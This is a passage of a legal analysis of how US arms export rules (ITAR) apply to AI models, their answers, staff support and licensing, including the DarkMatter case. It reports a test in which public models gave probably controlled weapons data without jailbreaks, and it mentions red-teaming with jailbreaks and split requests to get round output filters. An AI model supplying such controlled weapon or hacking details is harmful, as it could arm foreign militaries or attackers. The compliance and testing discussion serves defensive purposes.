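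Another free-speech argument is of little use against ITAR. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from certain economic sanctions. As Harvard Law Review notes, that protection is in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute. The Arms Export Control Act has no equivalent protection.

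A developer with a serious free-speech claim should go to court before publishing, as Bernstein did. If it loses, its weights are still private and it has made no unlicensed export, whereas a developer that publishes first and then loses could face penalties for downloads it can no longer stop.

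## When a model's answers or the developer's help fall under ITAR

A company can keep its model off the Munitions List and still export something that ITAR controls. Suppose DDTC has ruled that Product A, the public assistant, is outside ITAR. That ruling covers the software, but not any instructions Product A gives a user in Jakarta for making a missile part, or the work of an engineer the company sends to help a foreign air force with its radar.

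### How an unlisted model can produce controlled data

Information "required" for work on a defense article is technical data unless an exclusion applies. The definition on eCFR mentions blueprints, photographs and instructions, but sets no condition on who or what produced them. Just Security therefore concludes that information from an AI model can be technical data, just as an engineer's drawing can. That is the natural reading, and it fits the rule's purpose, because a correct drawing is equally useful to a foreign arms maker whoever made it.

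Code that a model writes can also be technical data if it is "directly related" to a defense article. A program for steering a listed torpedo could qualify even though the model that wrote it does not.

Most answers about hacking fall outside the definition because the software that people want to attack or repair is usually not a defense article. Commerce also treats most single exploits as unlisted items. Helping to design a covert phone-hacking system for a spy agency is different because Category XI(b), the entry for intelligence software, probably covers the finished system.

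| What a user abroad asks Product A for | Is the answer technical data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of how radar measures distance | No | Universities commonly teach the principle |
| A summary of what a fighter aircraft is for | No | The definition excludes general system descriptions |
| A passage from a weapons handbook on sale in bookstores | No | The passage is in the public domain |
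| A flaw in a payroll program, with code that exploits it | Probably not | Neither the program nor the exploit is likely to be a defense article |
| A working design for a system like KARMA | Probably | The design would be required to build a listed system |
| Exact tolerances for a missile part, worked out from scattered sources | Probably | A manufacturer needs them, and nobody has published them in that form |

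Many answers are more detailed than a lecture but less detailed than a blueprint. ITAR does not define "required", so a developer can argue that a general answer is helpful rather than required. For example, an explanation of why missiles need heat-resistant materials would interest a designer, but it would not be enough to make a nose cone. This argument gets weaker over a long conversation, in which a user can ask for a material, then a thickness, then the reason a prototype cracked. Just Security compares a future model used in this way to a technical consultant available on demand.

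### The Law Reform Institute's test

The main public evidence that models already produce such data comes from a Law Reform Institute test that Just Security described in 2025. Joe Khawam, the institute's managing director for legal and AI policy, spent more than a decade as a State Department attorney and advised on export controls, according to his Just Security biography.

The institute asked publicly available models from four leading US developers direct questions about several categories of defense articles on the Munitions List. It did not use "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An ITAR expert who had previously analysed commodity jurisdiction requests for DDTC helped assess whether the answers would probably count as technical data. Every model produced probable technical data in at least one category.

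The institute presents this as a proof of concept. It did not measure how often the models gave controlled answers or build anything to check that the answers were correct. It also withheld the categories to avoid showing people where to look. That was sensible, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the test.

The lack of a physical check also matters legally, because the wrong dimensions for a part are probably not "required" to make it. A partly correct answer is harder to classify, because an experienced engineer might find the mistake and use the rest. The expert's judgement is also not a ruling by DDTC, which might have seen some of the answers as general principles.

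Even so, a frontier developer can't easily assume, given this result, that its model never produces technical data. The test used no jailbreaks, so it probably understates what a determined user could have obtained in 2025. It is weaker evidence about any particular model in December 2026. Newer models are more capable, but some also have stronger safeguards, so a developer needs to test its own model.

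### Who exports an answer

When a user in Jakarta receives technical data from Product A, the data has been exported and someone is the exporter. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to control the sending of the item. ITAR does not expressly define the term but, as Just Security points out, uses it for the person who controls the export and must obtain authorisation.

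On that basis, Just Security argues that the exporter is the company that developed the model, runs it and gives the user access. The company chooses the safeguards and decides who can open an account. The foreign user is the recipient, and it would be odd to expect them to apply for an American export licence.

The developer's best reply is that the user asked for the information and may have supplied much of it. Similarly, the maker of a drawing program does not export the missile drawings that its customers produce. This comparison works well if an American engineer uploads a controlled drawing, asks Product A to tidy it up and emails the result to Jakarta, because the engineer chose to send the data abroad and is the obvious exporter. It works poorly if the foreign user types one sentence and the model provides the design, which a drawing program cannot do.

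Responsibility is less clear when the user reaches the model through another company's service. Suppose a German firm builds an engineering service on Product A. The developer sends an answer to the German firm, which passes it to a customer in Jakarta. If the answer is technical data, the developer has probably exported it to Germany and the German firm has probably reexported it. A contract can require the firm to check its customers, but it cannot make the developer's own export lawful.

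Civil liability is strict, so the government does not have to show that the company knew what Product A had written. Criminal penalties require wilfulness, which makes them unlikely for an isolated answer that the company tried to prevent. They become more likely if managers release a model unchanged after the company's own tests show that it reliably produces missile designs.

The restrictions also depend on the recipient's nationality and location. In an example from Just Security, the same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. Product A cannot reliably tell these people apart. The same problem arises when the company's foreign researchers use internal models.

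### What the public domain exclusion covers

Much of the information in a model's answers comes from published text, and ITAR excludes information in the public domain. If Product A repeats a paragraph from a library book on rocket engines, the paragraph does not become controlled. This exclusion probably covers a large share of answers about weapons.

The exclusion may not cover everything a model learned from the internet, because ITAR does not expressly count posting on a website as publication. A leaked manual on an obscure forum is a poor basis for claiming the exclusion.

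A model can also produce information that no source contains, for example by combining measurements from several papers, calculating a missing value and writing assembly instructions. Just Security argues that the result may be controlled even if all the source information was public. This is convincing where the model has solved a problem that the sources left open, but less so where it has only collected and organized facts. ITAR has no express rule on when a compilation of public facts becomes something new.

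The government has faced a similar problem with a human author. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work, although Morland said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material. The case concerned the Atomic Energy Act, whose secrecy rules are much broader than ITAR's, so it shows only that officials may object to a synthesis of public facts.

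Offering Product A to everyone does not make its answers public either. Each answer goes to one user, and a new design in a private chat is not generally accessible. To rely on the exclusion, a company would have to find the information in an earlier publication, which is feasible for a disputed answer but not for millions of answers a day.

### The lack of official guidance

Just Security reported in 2025 that neither DDTC nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs, and neither is known to have issued any as of December 2026.

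The closest example is the letter that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Rozenshtein thought the government was clearly trying to control dangerous outputs, and suggested that some might be "technology" under the EAR because they contain information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) likewise offers a narrow reading, in which BIS was concerned about the models' offensive outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models generally.

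The letter only weakly supports that theory. Harvard Law Review notes that it named the two models but did not mention individual outputs or identify the controlled items those outputs might help someone make. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). A withdrawn order to one company under the EAR gives other developers very little evidence of how DDTC would treat an answer under ITAR.

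A developer could argue that it had no fair warning that ITAR applied to a chatbot's answers. That might persuade DDTC to reduce a penalty, and it would make wilfulness harder to prove. It would not create an exemption, because the definition of technical data is already in force and has no exception for AI. The institute wants the government to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and to consider whether foreign models offer the same information. These priorities are reasonable, but a company cannot treat them as law.

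### When the developer's staff provide a defense service

Help from the company's employees can also fall under ITAR. Under the definition on eCFR, helping a foreign person with a defense article can be a defense service even if the company did not make the article. If a company engineer helps a foreign navy use Product A to correct the software in its torpedoes, the work falls under ITAR because the torpedoes are defense articles, even though Product A is an ordinary commercial model.

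Military training falls under ITAR even when it involves no defense article, so a class that teaches foreign officers to plan an attack with Product A is clearly covered. Teaching the same officers to write travel requests probably isn't covered, because it gives them no military skill, though the phrase "military training of foreign units and forces" could be read to include it.

It is less clear when helping a foreign intelligence agency counts as a defense service. Helping an agency operate a listed surveillance system does, but helping it summarise newspapers may involve neither a defense article nor military training. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's analysis, *Does the Proposed New ITAR Definition of ‘Defense Services’ Catch More*, calls this area of the current definition murky.

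Staff's help may fall under ITAR even if it uses only public information. Section 125.1, in eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, excludes public domain information from ITAR's controls. But an engineer who applies a published manual to a customer's missile is providing labour and judgement as well as information. In ArentFox Schiff's view, a defense service can be based entirely on public domain information.

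Industry has complained about this for years. DTAG (2012), the State Department's advisory group of defense exporters, reported that companies were hearing by word of mouth about advisory opinions with wide effects, such as one that instruction using public domain data could be a defense service. The group thought this undermined the safe harbour the public domain exclusion was meant to provide, and asked the department to publish such opinions. Its criticism is fair, but a developer still has to plan for the stricter view.

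### Project Raven

The DarkMatter prosecution is the closest real case to a cyber company helping a foreign intelligence service. In an operation called Project Raven, former US intelligence staff helped the United Arab Emirates hack its targets. CyberPoint originally did the work under a State Department agreement that required US approval before the company released information about hacking and prohibited it from targeting US persons.

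The Emirati government then moved the work to DarkMatter, and Baier, Adams and Gericke left CyberPoint to become senior managers at DarkMatter. According to the Justice Department, CyberPoint had repeatedly told its staff that their work was a defense service and that US persons would need a separate agreement to do it for DarkMatter. The three men did the work for DarkMatter without such an agreement.

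Between 2016 and 2019, they supported, directed and supervised the creation of KARMA and its successor. DarkMatter employees used such tools to obtain login credentials for accounts with American companies and to enter phones and computers around the world, including some in the United States.

In September 2021 the Justice Department charged the men with conspiring to violate the Arms Export Control Act and ITAR, and with conspiring to commit computer fraud and fraud involving login credentials. It filed a settlement at the same time. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to its terms:

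- Baier would pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, for a total of $1,685,000.
- All three would cooperate with the FBI and the Justice Department.
- They would give up any security clearances and never hold a US clearance again.
- They would accept limits on future work, including a ban on jobs that involve hacking into networks.

The State Department later barred each of them from ITAR trade for three years.

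The men's work was controlled even though they did it in Abu Dhabi for a foreign employer, and CyberPoint's permission did not cover their new jobs. Similarly, if an AI developer's engineers leave to build an AI hacking system for a foreign agency, they need their own authorisation. Managing such work also requires authorisation, since the charges covered direction and supervision as well as writing code.

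### Whether a model can provide a defense service

The Project Raven case does not settle whether an automated model provides a defense service when it answers a foreign user. Baier and his colleagues knew their customer, supervised a particular programme and had received warnings. A company whose model automatically answers someone it does not know has made no comparable decision about that user.

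If the answer contains technical data, it hardly matters whether it is treated as an export or a defense service. The current definition of a defense service includes furnishing technical data to a foreign person, so the same answer is both an unlicensed export and a defense service. The dispute is about answers that contain no technical data but still help someone with a weapon. For example, a foreign soldier might upload a photograph of a jammed howitzer, and Product A might explain the relevant page of a published manual.

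The government could argue that the company is furnishing assistance through its software. The wording on military training supports this broad reading because it covers correspondence courses, training aids and "media of all kinds", which can teach without a person present. When it proposed a new definition, the State Department (2024) explained that consulting would include giving a foreign person the means to conduct training in place of the American provider. A tutoring system that a developer built for a foreign artillery school fits that description well.

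The developer can answer that it offers the same general product to everyone and has not undertaken to help the soldier with his howitzer. The same State Department document supports distinguishing products from services, because it explains that exporting software or technical data alone is not a defense service under the main part of the proposed definition. A hosted model falls somewhere between a product and a service, since the company keeps running it.

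The developer has the better argument when the model is an ordinary public assistant. If that argument were wrong, a company could need a licence before its chatbot explained a library book to a foreign soldier. The argument is much weaker once the company adapts the model for a foreign military, connects it to the customer's weapons or has staff correct the model's answers. In those cases, people at the company have chosen to help a known customer with a known task, much as the managers at DarkMatter did.

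### The 2024 proposal on defense services

The State Department's July 2024 proposal would make the rules on intelligence work much clearer, and mostly stricter. It would control paid assistance that "creates, supports, or improves intelligence activities" of a foreign government, unit or force, even if no defense article is involved. Planning, analysis and training would count as assistance, and payment would include gifts and political favours.

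Under that rule, a developer would need permission to tune Product A for a foreign agency that analyses satellite photographs. An exception for information technology services that support general business activities might cover providing ordinary office software to the same agency. The department's explanation of the exception mentions cloud infrastructure and software as a service, which is encouraging for AI companies. But ArentFox Schiff asks whether AI would count as a "specific business sector" and so fall outside the exception. It also criticises the department for not defining "intelligence activities".

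The proposal would also add "disabling" and "degradation" to the kinds of help with defense articles that count as services. The department wants to make clear that the definition includes a cyber operation that shuts down a foreign radar without destroying it. It maintains that the current definition already covers this, so a developer should not treat the absence of those two words as permission to help one foreign government hack another's weapons.

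A separate part would cover help with organising foreign forces, planning or evaluating their operations, and improving their military capabilities. Translation and scheduling services would be exempt.

The department expected few new licence applications because most companies that do such work also handle defense articles. But defense firms warned that the proposal was too broad and would worsen delays in licensing and commodity jurisdiction cases, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed ITAR Defense Services Expansion to Cause Licensing Struggles, Industry Says* (2024). The department's estimate looks more doubtful now that general AI models can do intelligence analysis for customers who would once have hired a specialist.

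As of December 2026, the State Department is not known to have adopted the proposal. Stagg (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* that DDTC, after proposals in 2011, 2013 and 2015, intended to issue a final rule within about a year. The old definition was still in force in June 2026. Given that history, a developer should follow the current text but check any long contract with a foreign intelligence agency against the proposed version.

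In the same agenda, DDTC planned to count only a foreign person's current citizenships and permanent residencies when technical data is released to them. This would reduce the licensing problem for researchers who have given up Chinese citizenship.

### Practical controls on answers and support

No filter can make a full export decision about every answer. A specialist may need hours to classify one piece of information, and the decision also depends on the user's nationality and whether someone has already published the information. Blocking every subject on the Munitions List would avoid some violations, but it would also stop students from using the model to learn about radar and satellites.

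A company has to choose its subjects carefully because even an accurate filter makes many errors at scale. Suppose Product A gives foreign users 10 million answers a day, and one in 100,000 contains technical data. That is 100 controlled answers a day. A filter that catches 95% of them still misses 5 a day, or 1,825 a year. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers, it refuses about 100,000 legitimate requests a day. These figures are hypothetical, but under strict liability even a low miss rate is a legal risk.

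A sensible filter would therefore focus on the few subjects where detailed help could do the most damage, such as missile guidance or systems for covertly breaking into phones. It could allow explanations of general principles but block design values, manufacturing steps and help with failed prototypes. ITAR specialists should test the model on those subjects before release and after major updates, using both direct questions and jailbreaks. The company should also test whether a user can obtain a blocked design by splitting the request into many small ones.

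Human support is easier to control because the company usually knows the customer and can decide what its staff may do. It could sort requests from foreign governments before anyone starts work:

| Request | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| A foreign ministry cannot log in or has a billing question | Ordinary support staff can answer |
| A foreign army wants a general class on writing documents with Product A | Staff check the course materials and the uses the army plans to discuss |
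| An air force wants help connecting Product A to its radar | Staff stop and refer the request to export lawyers |
| An intelligence agency wants a version tuned for surveillance | Staff stop before discussing the design and refer it to export lawyers |
| A private contractor will not name its government customer | Lawyers find out who the customer is before any work begins |

Sales engineers need this training as much as technical staff, because they may start solving a customer's problem during a demonstration. A contract should describe the support specifically, such as "two days of training on document search, using the company's sample files", so that staff know the limit. "Help with AI adoption" is too broad, because it could cover choosing targets as well as resetting passwords. The company should also prohibit staff from giving informal help outside that description by email or video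 call.

The company should immediately tell a lawyer about events such as a safety test that produces a credible weapon design, a customer who uploads files marked as export-controlled, or a support request that mentions targeting or intercepted communications. It should suspend the activity and keep the relevant logs while the lawyer determines what happened. It should also restrict who can read the logs, because showing a controlled answer to a foreign colleague during the investigation could be another export.

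If the law remains unclear, the lawyer can ask DDTC for an advisory opinion (Braumiller Law Group, *Advisory Opinions From DDTC*, 2026). A useful request would identify the customer, the task and the exact work staff would do. If controlled data has already gone abroad, the company should consider a voluntary disclosure. Otherwise, the company can still redesign the work, decline it or apply for permission.

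## Licences, agreements and exemptions if a version is controlled

A licensed model is still a defense article subject to ITAR. The licence permits the exports it describes, and any other export is still forbidden.

Suppose Product C, the intelligence agency's version, falls under Category XI(b), and the Dutch defence ministry wants to use it with the agency's consent. The company would have to register, obtain at least one approval from DDTC, and then meet its conditions for years.

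### Registration and its cost

The company should have registered when it built Product C, before it had any foreign customer. According to eCFR's *Registration*, a senior officer who is a US person must sign the form and certify whether the company or its leaders have faced certain criminal charges. The officer must also declare whether foreign persons own or control the company and, if so, name the ultimate owners or controllers. An AI developer whose investors include foreign state funds should work this out before filing. Registration lasts a year, and the company must apply to renew it 30 to 60 days before it expires.

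The current registration fees took effect in January 2025, the first increase in fifteen years (Crowell & Moring, 2025). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration fees*, a new registrant pays $3,000 a year. A company renewing its registration pays $4,000 if it has recently had one to five favourable decisions from DDTC, plus $1,100 for each decision beyond the fifth. A company with twelve favourable decisions would therefore pay $11,700. DDTC does not charge for individual applications because the law authorises it to charge only for registration (Holland & Knight, 2024). For a frontier developer, these fees are trivial compared with the cost of lawyers and a separate computing environment.

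### The licence and the agreement

The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of approval the company may need. An export licence covers sending the item. To copy Product C's weights to a server in The Hague, the company would apply on Form DSP-5 if the weights are unclassified, or DSP-85 if they are classified. A technical assistance agreement covers defense services and wider sharing of technical data, such as when engineers train the ministry's analysts or adapt the model for them. Even with an agreement, the company would still need a licence to send the weights.

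If the ministry only sends prompts to Product C on American servers, the agreement fits better, because anything the company exported would be a service or technical data, not the weights. If the ministry wanted the fine-tuning recipe to produce its own version, the closest fit would probably be a manufacturing licence agreement, which lets a foreign party make American defense articles abroad. That category was written for factories, so the company should ask DDTC before relying on it.

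The company files its application through DDTC's online system. State Department regional and policy bureaus consider whether the export suits US foreign policy, and DDTC may check the customer and send the case to the Defense Department for a technical review. Some large sales also have to go to Congress, and DDTC cannot issue the approval until the review period ends. DDTC then approves the application, approves it with conditions, returns it for correction or denies it.

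In September 2025, a State Department official said that the average licence took 43 days and that applications involving South Korea had averaged 39 days over three years. The official said DDTC had returned almost 28% of the South Korean applications because they were incomplete or needed more information, and had denied only three (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). An application involving a close ally is therefore much more likely to be returned than denied. A company that has to file twice could wait about 86 days at the average pace, which is most of a four-month model cycle. A licence for a hacking system might take longer, since the average includes routine exports.

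### Conditions, retransfer and records

DDTC can attach conditions, known as provisos, to an approval. For Product C, it might allow only named units to use the model, require the weights to stay in the United States, or forbid certain targets, as CyberPoint's agreement did.

The ministry could not pass Product C to a Belgian partner without further authorisation. Sharing it with the ministry's own staff is also restricted. One exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lets an approved customer share unclassified items with employees who are nationals exclusively of NATO or EU members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, subject to conditions on location and confidentiality. A Dutch analyst who also has Moroccan citizenship would not qualify, but a different exemption may cover her if she holds a Dutch security clearance.

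A licence lasts four years, or until the company has delivered the authorised quantity or value. DDTC approves agreements for up to ten years and can extend them by amendment. The company must keep its records for five years after an approval expires, so an agreement running from January 2027 to January 2037 would require records until January 2042. For a model, sensible records would include the exact version supplied, the safeguards in place, the people with access and the help staff gave.

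New weights may not match the item DDTC approved, so the company should describe expected updates in its application and ask DDTC to cover them. Otherwise, a ten-year agreement could cover only a model that the company stopped using after four months.

### Exemptions for Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada

If the customer were British or Australian, the company might not need a licence. eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, in the text of June 2026, requires that:

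- the item or service go to a place physically inside Australia, Britain or the United States;
- each party be a registered and eligible US person, a national government department or agency of one of the three countries, or an "Authorized User" that the governments have vetted;
- the item not be on the Excluded Technology List;
- the transfer stay below the values that trigger notice to Congress, and not involve making significant military equipment abroad.

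The State Department counted more than 700 Authorized Users in the two countries by December 2025. It estimated that the Excluded Technology List ruled out about 18% of licence requests for them. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, against statutory limits of 30 days for exports under government-to-government agreements and 45 days for others.

The list in Supplement No. 2 to Part 126 of the Code of Federal Regulations excludes less intelligence software than one might expect. Under XI(b), it excludes only classified items and the classified technical data and services directly related to them. The same limit applies to codebreaking software under XIII(b). An unclassified Product C could therefore go to a British intelligence agency without a licence. The company should first ask the American agency about classification, especially if it trained the model on secret reports.

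A firm can sometimes use the exemption even when its work involves a customer's classified material. A commenter asked the State Department about an American firm that reads classified Australian files while advising Australia's defence department on an XI(b) system. The State Department replied that using classified information does not by itself make a service classified. If the service is itself classified and relates to a classified XI(b) item, the firm needs an agreement even if it sends no American technology abroad.

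The supplement also excludes Category XXI, the residual category, unless the State Department specifies otherwise in its written determination. This exclusion matters more for Product B, the version for vetted defenders. If the department brought Product B under ITAR by adding it to Category XXI, then by default a British bank could not use the exemption, even if it were an Authorized User.

Canada has separate exemptions in section 126.5, which rest on different legal authority and do not use the Authorized User system. They have their own list of exclusions, so an item that the company can send to the United Kingdom without a licence may still need one for Canada. Licence applications for Canada receive the same faster processing as those for Australia and the United Kingdom.

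| Who wants Product C | If it is unclassified | If it is classified |
|---|---|---|
| A British intelligence agency | Exemption probably available | Licence or agreement |
| An Australian contractor that is an Authorized User | Exemption probably available | Licence or agreement |
| A British bank that is not an Authorized User | Licence or agreement, unless another exemption fits | Licence or agreement |
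| A Canadian agency | Possibly exempt, after checking Canada's exclusions | Probably a licence or agreement |
| The Dutch defence ministry | Licence or agreement, unless another exemption fits | Licence or agreement |

A product exported under an exemption also remains subject to ITAR, so the British agency would need American authorisation to send Product C to Poland. The Congressional Research Service also lists an exemption for US government transfers, which might help if the American agency arranged to share the product with an ally.

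### Countries subject to a policy of denial

Section 126.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out a policy of denying approvals for certain countries, of which China matters most to an AI company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a company cannot avoid the policy by using an office there.

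The list changes with foreign policy. The State Department added Russia in March 2021, after finding that its government had used chemical weapons. On October 1, 2026, the department removed Syria (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). *US revises defense trade policy toward Syria, ending blanket denial policy* (Hadawe, 2026) described the change as the end of a comprehensive policy of denial. Exports to Syrian customers would still need an approval or an exemption, but the company's application would no longer face a presumption of denial. A company should therefore check the current list before each new export, even under a contract it has already signed.

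### Five agencies compared with the public

Licensing can work well for Product C because the company knows its customers. It would work very badly for Product A, the public assistant, if DDTC ruled it controlled. The table compares five allied agencies with a public service that 100,000 foreign users join each day. It assumes that each agency needs one licence and one agreement, that each member of the public needs one approval, and that DDTC grants them all at its average pace. The customer numbers are hypothetical.

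| | Product C for five agencies | Product A for the foreign public |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the first year | 10 | 36.5 million |
| Effect of a 43-day wait | Each agency starts about six weeks after the company applies | 4.3 million people are waiting at any time |
| Registration fee based on those approvals | $9,500 | About $40 billion |
| Checking how customers use the model | Embassy staff can visit five organisations | Most users have no premises to inspect |
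| Users from countries under a policy of denial | The company can avoid them | Some will apply every day |

Filing a separate application for each user would be impractical for a public service, and DDTC would not process 36.5 million applications. The company could try to cover many users in one application, but DDTC considers users' identities, nationalities and purposes when deciding whether to approve an export, and the company cannot provide these for people who have not yet signed up.

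Product B falls between the two. With 40 corporate customers, the company could plausibly get a licence for each one, though new customers would wait weeks for access. With several thousand, it would need a different kind of permission.

### Whether a general authorisation could fill the gap

In July 2022 the State Department experimented with such a permission by publishing two open general licences, which let anyone who met their terms act without applying individually. According to Baker McKenzie, they covered certain reexports and retransfers of unclassified defense articles, including retransfers to the Australian, Canadian and British governments. WorldECR's *State Department extends validity of two ITAR general licences* gives their legal basis as section 120.22(b), which is part of the section that also provides for advisory opinions.

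The pilot is a useful but narrow precedent because it covered items that had already left the United States. It would not have authorised an American company to give a foreign customer access to a model for the first time. The State Department (2023) extended the pilot by three years to collect enough data and to reassure companies that the licences would not expire sooner than ordinary ones. That extension ended on July 31, 2026, and the department is not known to have announced another. In December 2025, the department declined a request for a new open general licence that would have let Australia, Britain and the United States share items with other allies.

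The developer could also seek a comprehensive authorisation under section 126.14, which can replace many separate licences for a cooperative weapons programme such as the F-35 fighter. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) limits that section to NATO, Australia, Japan and Sweden. The authorisation might suit a joint allied project to build a cyber-defence system on Product C, but it would not cover a commercial subscription service, which is not a cooperative weapons programme.

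The State Department could write a new exemption, since the Arms Export Control Act allows regulations to make exceptions to the licence requirement. But the Act generally requires a binding agreement with a country before the President can exempt it from licensing, with special provisions for Canada and for Australia and the United Kingdom. A blanket exemption for all of NATO would therefore need agreements or action by Congress. A general licence with conditions and reporting duties might avoid this requirement because it is still a licence, though the State Department has not tried one for anything like a public AI service.

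A realistic version for Product B might cover an unclassified model on American servers, used by vetted organisations in listed allied countries, with named users and retained logs. A Dutch bank could then join without its own application, but the company could not open the product to the general public. The permission that Kelley and DiMolfetta reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came from Commerce, so it gives DDTC no ITAR precedent.

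### Keeping the control to one version

A company can limit these burdens by licensing only Product C and keeping its weights, data and code apart from the commercial line during development. The separation has to continue after delivery, because a controlled module remains a defense article even after someone builds it into an ordinary product.

If a Dutch contractor put Product C's module for extracting phone data into its own network-monitoring system, it would need American approval to sell the system to Poland, however small a part of it the module is. Commerce's rules often disregard American content that makes up no more than a quarter of a foreign product's value, but ITAR has no such general threshold. The contractor could avoid this requirement by selling the Polish customer a version without the module.

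ITAR can also apply to a product that contains no American code if it was made with American know-how. The State Department explained that when British or Australian users make defense articles from technical data or services exported under their exemption, those articles stay subject to ITAR's rules on reexport and retransfer. If a British firm used Product C's fine-tuning recipe to train its own intelligence model, it could therefore need American approval before sending that model to Poland, even if it did all the training on British computers.

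Friling Law warns that an AI layer that identifies targets or guides a weapon is unlikely to count as commercially separable from it. This is convincing for software written for the weapon, but less so for an unmodified general model that the weapon's operators also consult, because the same model is sold separately for commercial use. A company supplying both should deliver the general model as a separate product, with its own version number and contract, and put any weapon-specific code in a component that it can license on its own.

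### What allies object to, and why the government keeps control

These rules make American products less attractive abroad. In *Regulatory Friendly Fire*, Kausner (2026) writes that allies resent the limits on retransfer and fear ITAR's "taint", the burden they take on when they put American technology into their own systems. Kausner, an executive at the American defence company Anduril, declares a commercial stake in reform. He argues that foreign buyers have a reason to go elsewhere if they can get equivalent technology there, and that software can change within weeks while licences take months. He proposes merging ITAR into the EAR and giving trusted allies a general licence.

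Kausner gives no figures for lost sales. The value of authorised commercial arms exports rose 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, to $226.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. But that total is weak evidence about software, and a buyer of fighter aircraft has fewer alternatives than a buyer of a language model. A Dutch firm choosing a model to build into its products might well accept somewhat weaker performance to avoid seeking US approval for each foreign sale.

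Moving a product to Commerce's rules would not necessarily bring faster licences. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed technology exporters, and more than half of respondents reported that Commerce reviews took over 180 days on average, twice the statutory benchmark. Exporters with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, but DDTC's 43 days is far shorter. The main advantage of the EAR is that many exports need no licence.

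The government's case for keeping control is that approval lets it choose who receives a dangerous capability and set terms for its use. The State Department regulates services even when no technical data changes hands, partly to ensure that American expertise serves US security and foreign policy. It fears cases like DarkMatter, where employees hacked computers in the United States after CyberPoint's approved agreement no longer covered the work.

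Officials also check what happens to exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) report that in the 2025 fiscal year, refusal to cooperate led to 55 unfavourable findings, up from 32, and in nine cases officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Such checks can stop a bad export or block the next one. They are much less useful once a customer has the weights, because an inspector cannot count copies of a file as they would missiles in a warehouse. The company therefore has a practical reason to offer the Dutch ministry hosted access first, since DDTC could more easily approve an arrangement that the company can still switch off.

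## How the government can impose controls despite a favourable classification

A favourable ruling on Product B, the version for vetted defenders, would settle how the current Munitions List applies to the release that DDTC reviewed. The State Department could still change the list, or the Commerce Department could restrict the same product under the EAR, and either department can act within days.

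### Changing the Munitions List

Most federal agencies have to publish a draft and consider public comments before they change their regulations. The State Department can skip this step because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. It relied on that exemption in August 2026 when it extended the current wording of Category XI(b), the entry for intelligence software. The rule took effect two days after its publication on August 28.

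The department sometimes asks for comments anyway, so developers might get some warning of a new entry for AI models. But comments do not always change the outcome. In 2025 the department kept its new entry for large underwater vessels even though it agreed that some of them had civil uses. The Arms Export Control Act also makes adding an item easier than removing one, because only removals require 30 days' notice to Congress.

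The department can also act without a permanent amendment. Under section 126.2 of ITAR, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Trade Controls may temporarily suspend or modify any of the regulations when this serves US security and foreign policy. In principle, that official could add a temporary entry for models with strong hacking abilities while other agencies debated a permanent one.

### The temporary text of Category XI(b)

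The history of XI(b) shows how long a temporary change can last. After proposals in 2012 and 2013, the State Department rewrote the entry in a rule published in July 2014 that took effect on December 30. The department meant to clarify the entry without changing its scope. But the new text no longer mentioned software or the analysis of information, and the department later decided that exporters might think the entry no longer covered certain intelligence-analytics software. A company that sold a program for sorting intercepted messages could easily have read it that way.

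On July 2, 2015, after the permanent text had been in force for about six months, the department used section 126.2 to restore the missing words for 180 days. It has kept renewing the change, most recently until August 30, 2028, so the temporary text could be in force for more than 13 years.

This is strong evidence that the department can act quickly and leave a temporary rule in place for a long time, but weaker evidence that it would use section 126.2 to control something new. That is because in 2015 it was restoring an older control, and it still maintains that the analytics software "has been and remains controlled". Bringing general commercial models under ITAR for the first time would be a much larger step.

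The department's position also creates a risk for anyone who relies on a gap in the list. If the restored words only clarified the entry, a company that exported analytics software in early 2015 could not assume that its exports had been lawful. A developer that thinks it has found a similar gap should ask for a ruling before basing its business on that gap.

### Category XXI

Category XXI lets the State Department control an item that no other entry covers. The item can stay there until the department amends the appropriate part of the list. The director of DDTC's policy office decides what goes into the category, so the department could put Product B there without first writing an entry about AI.

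The item still has to provide a critical military or intelligence advantage. Product B's developer could argue that its model gives no such advantage if foreign models can do the same work. Anthropic made a similar comparison in June and found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws Fable 5 had found in a disputed test. But those flaws were fairly simple, so the comparison would not much help the developer's argument if its model can break into a hardened network by itself. The State Department is not known to have publicly placed an AI model in Category XXI.

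The State Department's options differ in how they treat exports that a company has already made.

| Measure | Who decides | Likely effect on earlier exports |
|---|---|---|
| A new or amended list entry | The State Department, in a published rule | None, unless the department maintains that the old text already covered the item |
| A temporary change under section 126.2 | The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Trade Controls | The same |
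| Placement in Category XXI | The director of DDTC's policy office | Probably none |
| A new ruling that an existing entry covers the item | DDTC | They may become violations, as in the Keysight case, though an earlier favourable ruling would be a strong defence |

### Limits on court review

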